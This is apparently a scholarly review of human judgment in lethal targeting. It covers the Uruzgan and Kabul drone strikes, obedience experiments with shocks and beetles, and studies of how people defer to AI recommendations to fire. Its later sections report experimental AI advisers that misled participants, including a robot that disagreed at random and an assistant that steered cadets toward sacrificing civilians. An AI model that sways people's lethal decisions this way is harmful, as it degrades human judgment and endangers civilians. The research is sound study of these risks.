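McHale established that the drone crew ignored or downplayed any information that the convoy was not an attacking force. Why they did so is more a matter of interpretation. One of the analysts told him that the crew's "desire to engage targets" got in the way of their assessments, and in the transcript they admire the truck as a target. Holder goes further and argues that the rules themselves shaped the search. On this reading, once the crew and the controller had decided that a strike was desirable, they treated the rules as a list of things to find (weapons, adult men and tactical movement) and never asked who the passengers were.

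This reading fits the drone crew well but the ground force commander less well, because he waited for hours and McHale praised his "tactical patience". Holder also writes that nobody in the transcript raised the possibility that the passengers were civilians, but the transcript covers only the crew's cockpit and its radio traffic, and people in Florida and Kandahar did have doubts. Holder acknowledges that one case can't show how common the pattern is.

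McHale also found that reports changed as they were passed on. He concluded that the crew had failed to relay assessments that could have prevented the strike. He blamed the crew and the command posts, and called the air controller "the most mature voice on the radio". Holder, however, faults the controller for arguing that a child counted as a combatant.

The last pressure, each person's reliance on the next, is mostly inferred from the testimony. The pilot was "not worried from our standpoint" about harm to civilians, because weighing it was the ground force commander's job. That commander relied on the pilot to tell him what was there. The night officer at Kandahar said he "just monitored". Laboratory experiments on obedience have tried to measure whether passing on someone else's order weakens a person's sense of responsibility, but for Uruzgan we have only what people said afterwards.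 McHale's findings on the command posts do confirm that staff who had the evidence failed to give the commander any analysis of it.

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, some of them at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior ones. According to Holder, McHale found no evidence that anyone had broken the laws of war or the rules of engagement.

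### Can commanders restrain?

McChrystal had tried to prevent such deaths. In July 2009 he issued a tactical directive that told troops to limit air strikes, especially on residential compounds, and to consider alternatives such as withdrawing. The focus on compounds made sense. The Joint Civilian Casualty Study found that, among air strikes that harmed civilians between 2007 and mid-2009, those involving a compound killed an average of ten civilians, compared with one in the others.

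Civilian casualties from air attacks then fell. Total civilian casualties caused by the coalition stayed roughly level through the first half of 2010, though troop numbers and operations were growing, and shootings at checkpoints and near convoys replaced air strikes as the largest cause. The United Nations attributed 596 civilian casualties to NATO and Afghan government forces in 2009, 61% of them from air strikes. In 2010, its mission in Afghanistan counted 171 civilian deaths from air attacks, about half the previous year's number. Civilian deaths in the war as a whole rose by 15% that year, mainly because of insurgent attacks.

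A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the directive caused the fall, but the timing and the shift away from compounds as targets are consistent with it. The directive's wording wasn't very new. According to the study, McChrystal's constant attention may have mattered more, since he raised civilian deaths in daily briefings and questioned subordinates about them. Marines told the study's researchers that the directive had stopped only air strikes that troops wanted but didn't need.

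The directive also had drawbacks. Some officers added restrictions of their own, and soldiers blamed it for failures it hadn't caused. After a battle at Ganjgal in September 2009, troops believed they were denied air support because of the directive, but Army investigators traced the failure to poor communication at a higher headquarters.

The directive may even have added some urgency at Uruzgan, because a rule that protects one kind of place gives people a reason to shoot before the target gets there. The vehicles were in open country, where the directive's restrictions on attacking compounds didn't apply. Petit was reluctant to keep watching because the vehicles might reach a compound, where his forces could no longer stop them, and the ground force commander deliberately attacked while they were in the open. McHale, though, thought the strike ran against the directive's intention.

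Cases in which a supervisor refused a strike are harder to find, partly because of how armed forces keep records. The study notes that units were asked, for official reports, about incidents that harmed civilians but not about those where someone held fire. According to testimony in McHale's file, teams under fire from compounds had sometimes asked Kandahar for air strikes, and the commander had sometimes refused. In a much better-known case from the top of the chain, President Trump announced in June 2019 that he had called off an attack on Iran ten minutes before it was due, because a general had told him that about 150 people would die. Unlike the ground force commander at Uruzgan, Trump had an estimate of the deaths and was not deciding while an American unit waited for rescue.

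Restraint from above can also be mistaken. In one engagement the study describes, a controller asked for a 2,000-pound bomb because several 500-pound bombs had failed. Staff at headquarters cheered the solution, but an officer who had not been following took the cheering for aggression and ordered another 500-pound bomb instead.

### Setting rules and pressing for a strike

Whether a commander restrains or incites therefore depends partly on the job he is doing. McChrystal and Benton were both senior officers far from Khod. McChrystal had time to review many past strikes and could see that most of the deaths happened in compounds. With no particular target in mind, he could weigh civilian deaths against military gains without watching apparent enemies approach on a screen. Benton was reacting to one video. He knew less about it than the captain at Kandahar, but his rank made his opinion hard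 to ignore.

A senior officer who presses for a strike may be right. If the vehicles had been carrying Taliban, soldiers might have died because the deputy waited. But pressure from above is least useful when the superior has no information that the subordinate lacks, and it can silence someone who knows more. Claudia Hauer, who teaches ethics at the US Air Force Academy, interviewed drone pilots about such pressure. One pilot recalled warning the controller that children were in view. The controller reportedly replied that he could see them too and that the pilot would shoot when told to. Hauer withheld the pilots' names and reconstructed the quotations, so the story is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it does show that a report of children can be heard and understood without affecting what the pilot is told to do.

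Eleven years after Uruzgan, American forces made a similar mistake in Kabul, even though the lessons of McHale's report were available. A suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members at the airport on 26 August 2021, and commanders expected another attack. On 29 August they followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and mistook its driver's errands for preparations for an attack. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. The drone strike killed him and nine of his relatives, including seven children. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. He found no violation of the law, but noted that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. Said recommended assigning someone in the strike team to challenge its assumptions. Analysts had in effect done this at Uruzgan, but the person who needed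 to hear them was not in the conversation.

### When every input agrees

Sometimes there is nobody to challenge the decision to fire. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan, in August 2009. The platoon had been in a firefight for twenty hours when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with high-powered scopes reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

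Ramos uses the episode to argue that humans should keep the decision to kill in ground combat. He thinks autonomous weapons might work at high altitude or in the open ocean, but that in a ruined street a soldier has to infer what a crouching child or a figure at a window is about to do, while software only matches patterns. He accepts that AI could help by combining sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, and says this might have changed the outcome that day.

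His own case gives this argument little support. A trained, experienced human supervisor with a direct link to the observers made the wrong decision. A machine with the same reports would probably have fired as well, so the episode doesn't show that human judgement is safer. It also can't establish Ramos's belief that machines will always lack such judgement, because that depends on evidence about machines.

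If anything, it supports his concession. The agreement between the intercepts, the snipers and the gunners was persuasive, much as the matching radar reports were in 2003, and a system that had found a discrepancy could have given Ramos a reason to wait. But finding a discrepancy only helps if people act on it. At Uruzgan the analysts had already typed that the vehicles were too far away to be flanking anyone, and the drone crew dismissed it.

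The episode better supports a different reason for keeping a human in charge, which is that one person can answer for the decision. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. Anyone who asks why those two Rangers were shot can get an answer from him. The families from Uruzgan got no such answer from a chain of supervisors in which several people had each supplied part of the decision.

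## Experiments on orders: how commanders, intermediaries and subordinates treat a victim

The Uruzgan investigators could only ask people afterwards how responsible they had felt for a strike that many others had helped bring about. Psychologists can test this more directly by letting one volunteer decide whether to hurt somebody, having another pass on an order to do it and a third press the button, and then comparing what each does and feels.

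### Milgram's experimenter

Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments of this kind at Yale in the early 1960s. Participants believed they were helping with memory research. Each played a teacher who had to punish a learner's mistakes with electric shocks, rising from 15 volts to a potentially lethal 450. The learner was an accomplice who received no shocks, but recorded protests grew stronger as the voltage rose. If a teacher hesitated, an experimenter in the same room urged them on with a fixed series of prompts. In the standard version, 26 of 40 participants (65%) continued to 450 volts.

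The experimenter's position was much like that of a test overseer. He could have ended the session at any moment, but he was the main reason it continued. When Milgram had him leave the room and give instructions by telephone, only 9 of 40 participants went to the end. Some told him they were raising the voltage while they kept giving the lowest shock. Distance from the victim increased obedience. When a second accomplice worked the switch and the participant only helped to run the test, 37 of 40 stayed to the end.

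Later researchers have criticised both the figures and Milgram's explanation of them. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (Götz, Mitschke and Eder, 2023) describes a re-analysis of Milgram's archive that found that participants who doubted the set-up gave stronger shocks on average than those who believed in it. So some of the apparent cruelty probably came from people who thought nobody was being hurt.

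Milgram argued that an obedient person enters an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for the result. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that people obey because they identify with the experimenter's scientific project, which they call "engaged followership". Neither account fits all the evidence. For example, few of Milgram's obedient participants explained themselves by citing the value of science. Reminding soldiers of their responsibility should help if Milgram was right, but if Haslam and Reicher are right, it may do little for a soldier who believes in the mission.

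Ethics committees would no longer allow researchers to make people believe they might be killing someone, so most of the newer experiments use mild harm. One advantage of this is that the shocks can be real.

### Deciding and passing on

An intermediary passes on an order to harm that someone else gave. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, compared intermediaries with commanders who were free to choose. They recruited 40 people in pairs, and the two members of each pair took turns as victim. The other member lay in a brain scanner and watched live video of the victim's hand, which twitched at each shock. The shocks were real and mildly painful, and each one earned the person in the scanner five cents.

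Every participant went through three conditions of 60 trials each. In two of them, the participant was a commander, who heard "you can decide" and then ordered a shock or no shock. Either a human assistant or a simple machine pressed the corresponding button. In the third, the participant was an intermediary, whom the experimenter told to order a shock on 30 trials and no shock on the other 30, and who passed these orders on to the human assistant. Caspar and colleagues then repeated the procedure with 48 new people, measuring electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) instead of scanning.

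| | Commander of a human | Commander of a robot | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks in 60 trials, scanner study | 24.3 | 24.1 | 24.6 |
| Shocks in 60 trials, EEG study | 22.5 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Felt responsibility, scanner study | 81% | 82% | 56% |
| Felt responsibility, EEG study | 76% | 86% | 56% |

In the scanner study the victim received about the same number of shocks in all three conditions. This doesn't show that orders made no difference, because the number of shocks given under orders depends on how many the experimenter asked for. Commanders chose a shock on about 40% of their trials, while intermediaries passed on about 82% of the orders to shock. At the same rate of compliance, the victim would have received about 41 shocks if the experimenter had ordered 50 instead of 30, and about eight if the experimenter had ordered ten.

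The averages also don't show how much people differed. Some free commanders ordered no shocks, while others ordered one on nearly every trial. The intermediaries' totals varied much less. Orders made some people hurt a victim they would have spared, and held back others who would have given far more than 30 shocks. The authority in this experiment wanted a moderate amount of harm, so the two effects roughly cancelled out in the averages.

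In the EEG study, intermediaries gave about five more shocks than commanders, although the evidence for this difference is weak. Caspar and colleagues suggest that people lying in a scanner with headphones on felt further from the experimenter and so disobeyed a little more often. If so, this resembles the drop in obedience when Milgram's experimenter left the room.

The responsibility ratings are clearer. In both studies, people felt much less responsible when they passed on an order than when they made the decision. But intermediaries, unlike commanders, were both under orders and in the middle of a chain, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann separated them in a 1974 variation on Milgram's experiment by giving orders both to people who passed them on and to people who carried them out. Those who passed them on obeyed more.

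### What the brain measures add

Caspar and colleagues also tested whether commanders and intermediaries respond less to the victim's pain. The scans came from only 23 people. The researchers had to exclude 12 others who gave too few shocks to analyse, so the results leave out many of the people most reluctant to hurt someone.

The scans of the 23 volunteers showed no clear difference between commanding and relaying, though the researchers note that a sample of this size could reliably detect only a large one. They also compared the scans with those from an earlier experiment, in which other volunteers pressed the shock button themselves and responded more strongly in some brain regions that are active when people watch others in pain. This is consistent with the idea that both commanders and intermediaries are somewhat shielded from what they cause. But the comparison is between different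 people in different experiments, and the researchers warn against inferring a feeling such as empathy directly from activity in a brain region that has several functions.

In EEG recordings from about 30 people, one component of the brain's response to seeing a shock was larger when a commander had used the robot than when they had used a human. In a third study, with about 20 usable recordings, the same component was larger in people commanding a robot than in people relaying orders to one. The researchers interpret this to mean that a commander can shift some responsibility onto a human assistant but not onto a machine.

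Commanders ordered as many shocks through the robot as through the human, so this finding is not reassuring for military use of robots. The robot only pressed the button it was told to press, and the commanders always knew whom they were hurting. The result may therefore be relevant to remote-controlled weapons, but an autonomous weapon selects its own target.

### Feeling like the author of an order

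The sense of agency is the feeling of having caused an action and its consequences. Psychologists often measure it indirectly, because people who are asked about it directly may give the answer that makes them look good. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. People tend to perceive the delay as shorter when they acted voluntarily than when something else moved their finger, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

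In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) used this measure to study what happens to the sense of agency when one person orders another to cause harm. It might pass to the commander, which they considered the optimistic possibility, or disappear, which they considered the pessimistic one. Thirty-six women, in groups of three, rotated through the roles of commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the commander watched while the agent chose freely whether to give a shock. In the other, the commander stood beside the agent and gave an order on every trial.

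The results mostly support the pessimistic possibility. Agents estimated the delay at 437 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 487 when they followed orders. Commanders estimated 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they watched. So on this measure, commanders felt no more like the author of a shock they ordered than of one they only witnessed.

Participants' self-reports were different. They rated their responsibility at 81.5% as commanders, not significantly below the 89% they reported as free agents, and at 41% under orders. It seems that a commander can sincerely accept responsibility for an order without the immediate feeling that normally accompanies causing something. Armies hold commanders responsible for what their soldiers do, and nothing here suggests that commanders would dispute this, but they may lack that feeling at the moment when it could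 make them hesitate.

It is less clear that the feeling would make much difference. In the 2022 EEG study, commanders who felt a stronger sense of agency or responsibility ordered fewer shocks. These are correlations, and people who dislike hurting others may feel more responsible to begin with. In the 2018 experiment, participants gave slightly more shocks as commanders than as free agents (31.6 against 29.2 in 60 trials). Distance from the act could explain this, but so could money, because a commander's order to shock earned five cents for the agent as well as the commander.

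### Cadets with permission to refuse

Almost all of this research used civilians, who don't spend their working lives under orders. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, compared 53 officer cadets from Belgium's Royal Military Academy with 56 civilians. Each participant lay in a scanner for two runs. In each run, an experimenter ordered a shock on 80 trials and no shock on the other 40. The victim was an accomplice whose hand twitched painlessly, but participants had felt the shocks themselves and had reason to believe they were real.

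The civilian half of the data comes from Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar (2024), *When the brain says "No!"*. Nobody refused in the pilot tests because, the researchers explain, participants had not dared to disobey in an experiment at a hospital. The researchers therefore added a statement to the instructions telling participants that they were "not obliged to follow my instructions" and that the decision was ultimately theirs.

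With this permission, 62% of cadets in one run and 66% in the other refused at least a tenth of the orders to shock, as did 75% and 71% of civilians. A tenth is a low threshold, since someone could meet it by refusing eight orders and carrying out the other 72. Every cadet refused at least once, but only 6 of the 53 refused more than 90% of the orders, compared with 14 of the 56 civilians.

The cadets were also more obedient when obedience protected the victim. Five civilians repeatedly gave shocks after the experimenter told them not to, but no cadet did. An army could reasonably see both results as signs of good discipline. Discipline makes a soldier more likely to follow harmful and restrictive orders alike, so its effect on the victim depends largely on what the commander wants.

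Cadets who often refused reported more guilt and sadness about the shocks, and this link was stronger than among civilians. Cadets also seemed to have a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed, although one of the two statistical methods did not support this. The researchers suggest that refusing is harder for someone trained to obey, and recommend teaching soldiers about the psychology of refusal as well as their legal duty to reject unlawful orders.

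The comparison has some weaknesses. Civilians kept the five cents they earned per shock, while the cadets' money went to charity, so a cadet who refused reduced the donation. More importantly, a researcher gave the orders, and the cadets wore civilian clothes and had no reason to think that refusing would affect their careers. An earlier experiment, *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020), came closer to military life by having either a ranked officer or a civilian give the orders. According to Tricoche and colleagues, earlier research found that privates and junior cadets differ more from civilians in their sense of agency than officers do. This matters for weapons because the person watching the screen may be quite junior.

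### What this means for a veto

The pilot tests suggest that permission to refuse can matter a great deal, but they were not a controlled comparison. Götz and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which they asked people to drop live beetles into an electric grinder and switch it on, supposedly to study what destruction feels like. A hidden compartment kept the beetles safe. Half of the participants received a plain instruction, and the other half received almost the same instruction with a reminder that the decision was theirs.

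In the first experiment, 22 of 23 people killed the beetles after the plain instruction, and 7 of 22 did so after the reminder. In the second, 22 of 31 killed them after the plain instruction and 11 of 30 after the reminder. The difference was smaller in the second experiment, but still large given that the reminder added only a few words.

Before the first experiment began, all participants heard that they could leave at any point without giving a reason, so both groups had the right to refuse. The groups differed in whether the person giving the instruction mentioned their freedom to choose at the moment they had to act. This suggests that a line in a manual allowing operators to withhold fire won't achieve much by itself. If an operator believes that the commander expects a strike, a working stop button may help little, even though it gives the operator what Sterz and colleagues call causal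 power. A commander who wants operators to have a real veto should probably mention it when giving the order and repeat it when someone hesitates.

Telling operators they are free to refuse is easier than making it true. Participants in Belgium and Germany faced no punishment for refusing, but operators may, and even having to report each override can discourage operators from intervening. Training may also help. Fabre, Matton and colleagues studied student pilots under the influence of a risk-taking captain, and they hope their work will lead to training that helps junior pilots stick to a safe decision when an experienced captain disagrees.

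Permission to refuse also doesn't give the operator better information. The participants in these experiments knew exactly what would happen if they obeyed, and refusing always spared the victim and cost them a few cents at most. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 could have held fire, but had little way of knowing that it should. A crew that feels free to refuse will also sometimes refuse to shoot at a real missile, so it makes sense to encourage refusal most strongly where waiting carries little risk, for example when a drone is following a vehicle that is driving away from friendly troops.

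### Ordering a drone onto civilians

A 2021 experiment used a situation closer to war. Thirty-three people played drone operators whose aircraft was about to crash because of a fault. They could steer it onto a civilian site, killing the people there, or onto a military site, where it would destroy equipment but kill nobody. When they were free to choose, they almost always sacrificed the equipment. When they were ordered to protect the equipment for unexplained strategic reasons, they crashed the drone on the civilians about a third of the time.

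Most decisions still went against the order, which is more resistance than Milgram found in his standard version, perhaps because the order was so hard to justify. But the deaths were imaginary, so participants faced nothing worse than some discomfort whether they obeyed or disobeyed. The change from almost never to about a third is better evidence than the third itself, because participants had the same two options and the same information about the victims in both conditions. An unexplained order was enough to change many of their decisions.

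EEG recordings suggested that participants found the choice harder under orders and reacted more negatively after disobeying than after obeying. If so, some people may obey a harmful order partly because refusing feels worse. As with the other EEG results, the electrical responses could be interpreted differently.

### Feeling responsible and obeying anyway

In the second experiment by Götz and colleagues, people who obeyed an instruction to kill beetles still felt responsible, which counts against Milgram's view that obedience works mainly by removing responsibility. When asked after each task, the 33 people who went through with the killing rated their responsibility close to the top of the scale, and higher than for grinding coffee beans, even though the experimenter told anyone who hesitated that he himself was responsible. They also felt worse than after grinding the beans, and their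 skin conductance, a sign of stress, rose.

This seems to contradict the shock experiments, in which orders cut felt responsibility to 56% or 41%. The results differ partly because the shock experiments compared the same person's ratings with and without orders. Götz and colleagues compared beetles with beans, and separately compared 22 people who had killed after a plain instruction with 11 who had killed after a reminder of their freedom. They found no significant difference between those two groups, but with so few people they could easily have missed a moderate one. Their participants also believed they were killing the beetles themselves, whereas an intermediary only passes a message along.

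Both findings can therefore be right. Orders probably do reduce the feeling of responsibility, especially for people in the middle of a chain, but much of it often remains and people obey regardless. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on operators' sense of responsibility to prevent wrongful attacks. Making someone sign for each strike may well increase that sense, but the beetle experiment shows that people can feel almost fully responsible for something they dislike doing and still do it because someone asked.

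### From mild shocks to war

The percentages in these experiments cannot serve as estimates of how soldiers behave. A mild shock to a consenting volunteer is a very small harm, and participants may reasonably trust a university not to let them cause a serious one. Both make obedience easier than it would be under an order to kill. But soldiers face pressures that no laboratory reproduces, such as punishment for disobedience, loyalty to a unit, and fear that holding fire will get friends killed. They may also believe that the target is an enemy who deserves to die.

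Even small changes to the story can change what people choose. Christen, Narvaez and colleagues (2021), in *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, put US Air Force cadets and civilian students in charge of a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and asked whether they would sacrifice one person to save five. Participants became less willing to do so as the social value of the one person increased, especially when the mission was military. If people weigh the same lives differently depending on the type of mission, it is hard to predict their behaviour in combat from a task about pocket money.

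Another difference is that harming someone was never the right choice in the shock and beetle experiments, whereas in war it sometimes is. A subordinate who refuses a lawful and necessary order may cause more deaths than one who obeys. The experiments measure whether people will resist an authority, but a commander also needs to know whether they will resist at the right times.

The direction of these effects is the finding most likely to carry over. In experiments involving beetles, shocks and imaginary drones, people harm more readily when an authority tells them to, and they resist more when the authority is absent or reminds them that they may choose. Soldiers are unlikely to be entirely immune to this influence, and the cadets were not immune.

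The experiments also don't let intermediaries change the information they pass on, which mattered a great deal at Uruzgan. Caspar's intermediaries had two buttons and could only pass on an order or reverse it. The drone crew in Nevada could also decide what to tell the ground force commander, and it changed the analysts' reports of children to "possible children". To study this, researchers would have to let intermediaries reword messages.

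## Experiments on machine advice: how people decide whether to kill when an AI recommends

The participants in the shock and beetle experiments knew what would happen if they obeyed. Advice from a machine, by contrast, can change what a person believes about the target. A human in the loop usually starts from a machine's output, such as a symbol on a screen or a recommendation to fire. Requiring their approval prevents errors only if they can notice when the machine is wrong. Psychologists have tested this by asking people to identify a target, having a machine contradict them, and recording whether they change their minds.

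### A robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment using a simulated drone mission with 12 rounds. In each round, the participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. A tick over a building meant enemies and a wavy line meant civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the participant said which mark it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then agreed or disagreed. The participant answered and rated their confidence again, then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

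The researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. They told participants that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so never firing was not a safe choice. The robot introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decisions were theirs. It could not see the images, and it disagreed with participants in half of the rounds regardless of who was right. Participants never found out whether their answers were correct.

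In the first experiment, 135 students made initial identifications that were right 72% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell to 54%. They also went against their first identification in 62% of the decisions about the missile. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In a second experiment, conducted online, 423 Americans reversed 67% of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is below chance. A plain machine that showed its answer in a text box was nearly as influential as a talking humanoid with facial expressions (65% against 68%).

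There were only two possible answers, so when the robot contradicted people who were right 72% of the time, it was wrong about 72% of the time. Participants would have done better to ignore it, but they could not easily have known that. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who thinks they are nearly guessing would expect even a perfect adviser to contradict them about half the time, which is how often this robot did. So they probably deferred because they overestimated the robot's accuracy, not because they were too timid to resist it. Holbrook and colleagues also found that people who thought the robot more intelligent reversed their answers more often, which fits this explanation.

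The robot's agreement also misled people. They became 16 points more confident when it confirmed their answer, although its agreement was random and so was no evidence that they were right. Patriot operators in 2003 were similarly misled when a second radar seemed to confirm the first.

In both experiments, people were less likely to reverse themselves when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies. Holbrook and colleagues read this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation, and suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm more than bad advice to hold back. That would be an advantage of having a human approve attacks. But the participants were in no danger. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was flying at them, and people in that position may be less willing to doubt a machine that recommends firing.

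### When people can see for themselves

Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to check the robot's assessment against, but participants in an Australian experiment could watch the target throughout. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon protecting a reconnaissance team. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near the team. The rules allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. The researchers had added boxes and labels to some clips to imitate object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

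Dobos and colleagues found no detectable difference in how often trainees made the right decision with correct labels, incorrect labels or no labels. They think the trainees trusted their own eyes, and had perhaps become sceptical because the briefing warned that labels could be wrong. The labels also put less pressure on people than Holbrook's robot did, because they only named objects, while the robot argued for an answer and objected again if the participant held firm.

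The trainees ignored the machine, but their own judgment was often poor. In one series of clips the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera, and trainees did far worse with the camera, where the mistake was to shoot. If the published model is an ordinary logistic one, its estimates for the sharper footage imply that they decided correctly more than nine times in ten when they saw the rifle, but only about three times in ten when they saw the camera. A correct label could have prevented some of those mistaken shootings. With only 81 participants, the experiment may have missed a moderate benefit from correct labels, but it does not support the hope that pointing out a harmless object will stop people from firing at the person holding it.

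### Knowing how far to trust the machine

How much people rely on a machine also depends on what they know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

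People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this account, novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts know its limits. The evidence for the most knowledgeable group comes from few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

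Because the advice was often right, changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. A better sign of skill is the share of changes that corrected an error instead of creating one. Among participants who had done badly in practice rounds, this share rose with background in AI, from about half to nearly 70%.

Skill at the task also helped. People who had identified every aircraft correctly in practice changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got none right. The skilled group also followed a tested AI more often than an untested one (20% against 16%), while the unskilled group hardly distinguished between them.

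In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to settle the answer, cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the survey participants did so in 9.0%. Those are percentages of all trials in these rounds, including those in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the survey participants about 18%.

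Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, but this comparison can't establish that. The surveys took place in 2022 and 2025, and the public had much less experience of AI. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% right in practice, while the public got 52%, little better than guessing. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, so something besides these probably contributed.

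The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean distrust is a much bigger problem than overtrust. That figure is probably too high. They count advice as followed only if the participant changed their answer, and the number of trials matches the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. So the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and there was nothing to change.

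### Advice about whose lives count

Identifying an aircraft has a right answer. Commanders also have to decide how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians', and a machine could influence that too. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who spent three months in command-and-control exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence and helped to check targets. For 41 of the cadets the assistant was a robot, and for the other 21 it was a person. At the end, each cadet chose one of five outcomes for an imaginary war:

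| Option | Approximate total deaths |
|---|---|
| Sacrifice all soldiers, save all civilians | 6 million |
| Sacrifice most soldiers, save most civilians | 6 million |
| Balance the losses | 5 million |
| Sacrifice most civilians, save most soldiers | 5 million |
| Sacrifice all civilians, save all soldiers | 4 million |

The assistant then advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. This led 30 of the 62 cadets to change their answers, at nearly the same rate whether the assistant was a robot (20 of 41) or a human (10 of 21). When the same assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. About half of the 30 ended up back at their original answer.

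Some cadets who had worked with the robot wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, yet the cadets with the robot as a group changed their decisions as often as those with a human adviser. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. Still, an armed force shouldn't assume that officers who say they distrust machines in general won't be influenced by a particular recommendation.

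The fixed order makes the second result hard to interpret. Everyone first heard the advice to minimise total deaths, and most cadets had started out closer to protecting civilians. When they moved back towards protecting civilians, they may have been following the new advice, returning to their own opinion, or discounting the adviser because the new advice contradicted the old. Tossell and colleagues could have separated these explanations by reversing the order for half of the cadets and by asking another group the same question three times without advice. The second recommendation probably had some effect of its own, because 19 cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they started, and only one ended up less protective.

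The survey format is another weakness. After three months of working together in person, the cadets received the advice as text in a questionnaire. One cadet with a human adviser wrote that they couldn't remember who the adviser was. So the experiment may have measured how people respond to a suggestion in a survey rather than to a trusted colleague.

Even so, the first shift matters for the design of military software. The cadets already had the death tolls, so the assistant's advice added no new facts. It only specified which total to minimise, and nearly half of them changed their answer. A targeting system that always puts expected losses among its own side's troops at the top of the screen could have a similar influence without any factual error. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing the competing considerations at the same time.

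### Safer decisions, weaker responsibility

If people make worse decisions when they have more options, a designer can remove the bad ones. In *Don't blame me*, 274 people oversaw an autonomous delivery drone through ten short flights. In each flight the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the overseer had up to seven seconds to choose from six actions. Depending on the group, an AI either left all six available or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine flights it never removed the right action.

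People who could select only one action chose faster and more accurately than everyone else, but they felt less responsible when the drone crashed. If the safest arrangement is for the human only to confirm the machine's choice, there may be nobody who can properly answer for the outcome.

Two options were enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility, and people with four or six felt no more responsible than people with two. People with two options still felt responsible, probably because they had to work out which was better and could have chosen the other. People with a single action could reject it, but rejecting it could not have saved the drone, and participants in every group rarely rejected all the actions on offer.

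Cutting the choice from six actions to two did not measurably improve accuracy, so having two options did not give both safety and responsibility. Accuracy improved only when people had no real choice left.

The feeling of responsibility can also be misleading. The researchers asked about responsibility after a tenth flight in which every action led to a crash. People with two or more options felt responsible even though they could not have prevented it. A designer could exploit this by giving operators choices that make no difference, and the operators might then accept blame for a machine's failure. *Don't blame me* warns against such pseudo-choices, and Sterz and colleagues' requirement of causal power would rule them out.

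Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) looked for the same conflict in decisions to attack. In their Belgian experiment, *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, 31 cadets saw a simulated radar grid with groups of allied soldiers and, in two-thirds of the trials, one enemy. If they left the enemy alone, five allies always died. In the difficult trials, attacking put 10, 20 or 30 allies at a 10% to 50% risk of death, with the risk depending on how close they were. With 20 allies at a 30% risk, an attack would kill six on average, so holding fire was better. With 10 allies at a 40% risk, it would kill four, so attacking was better.

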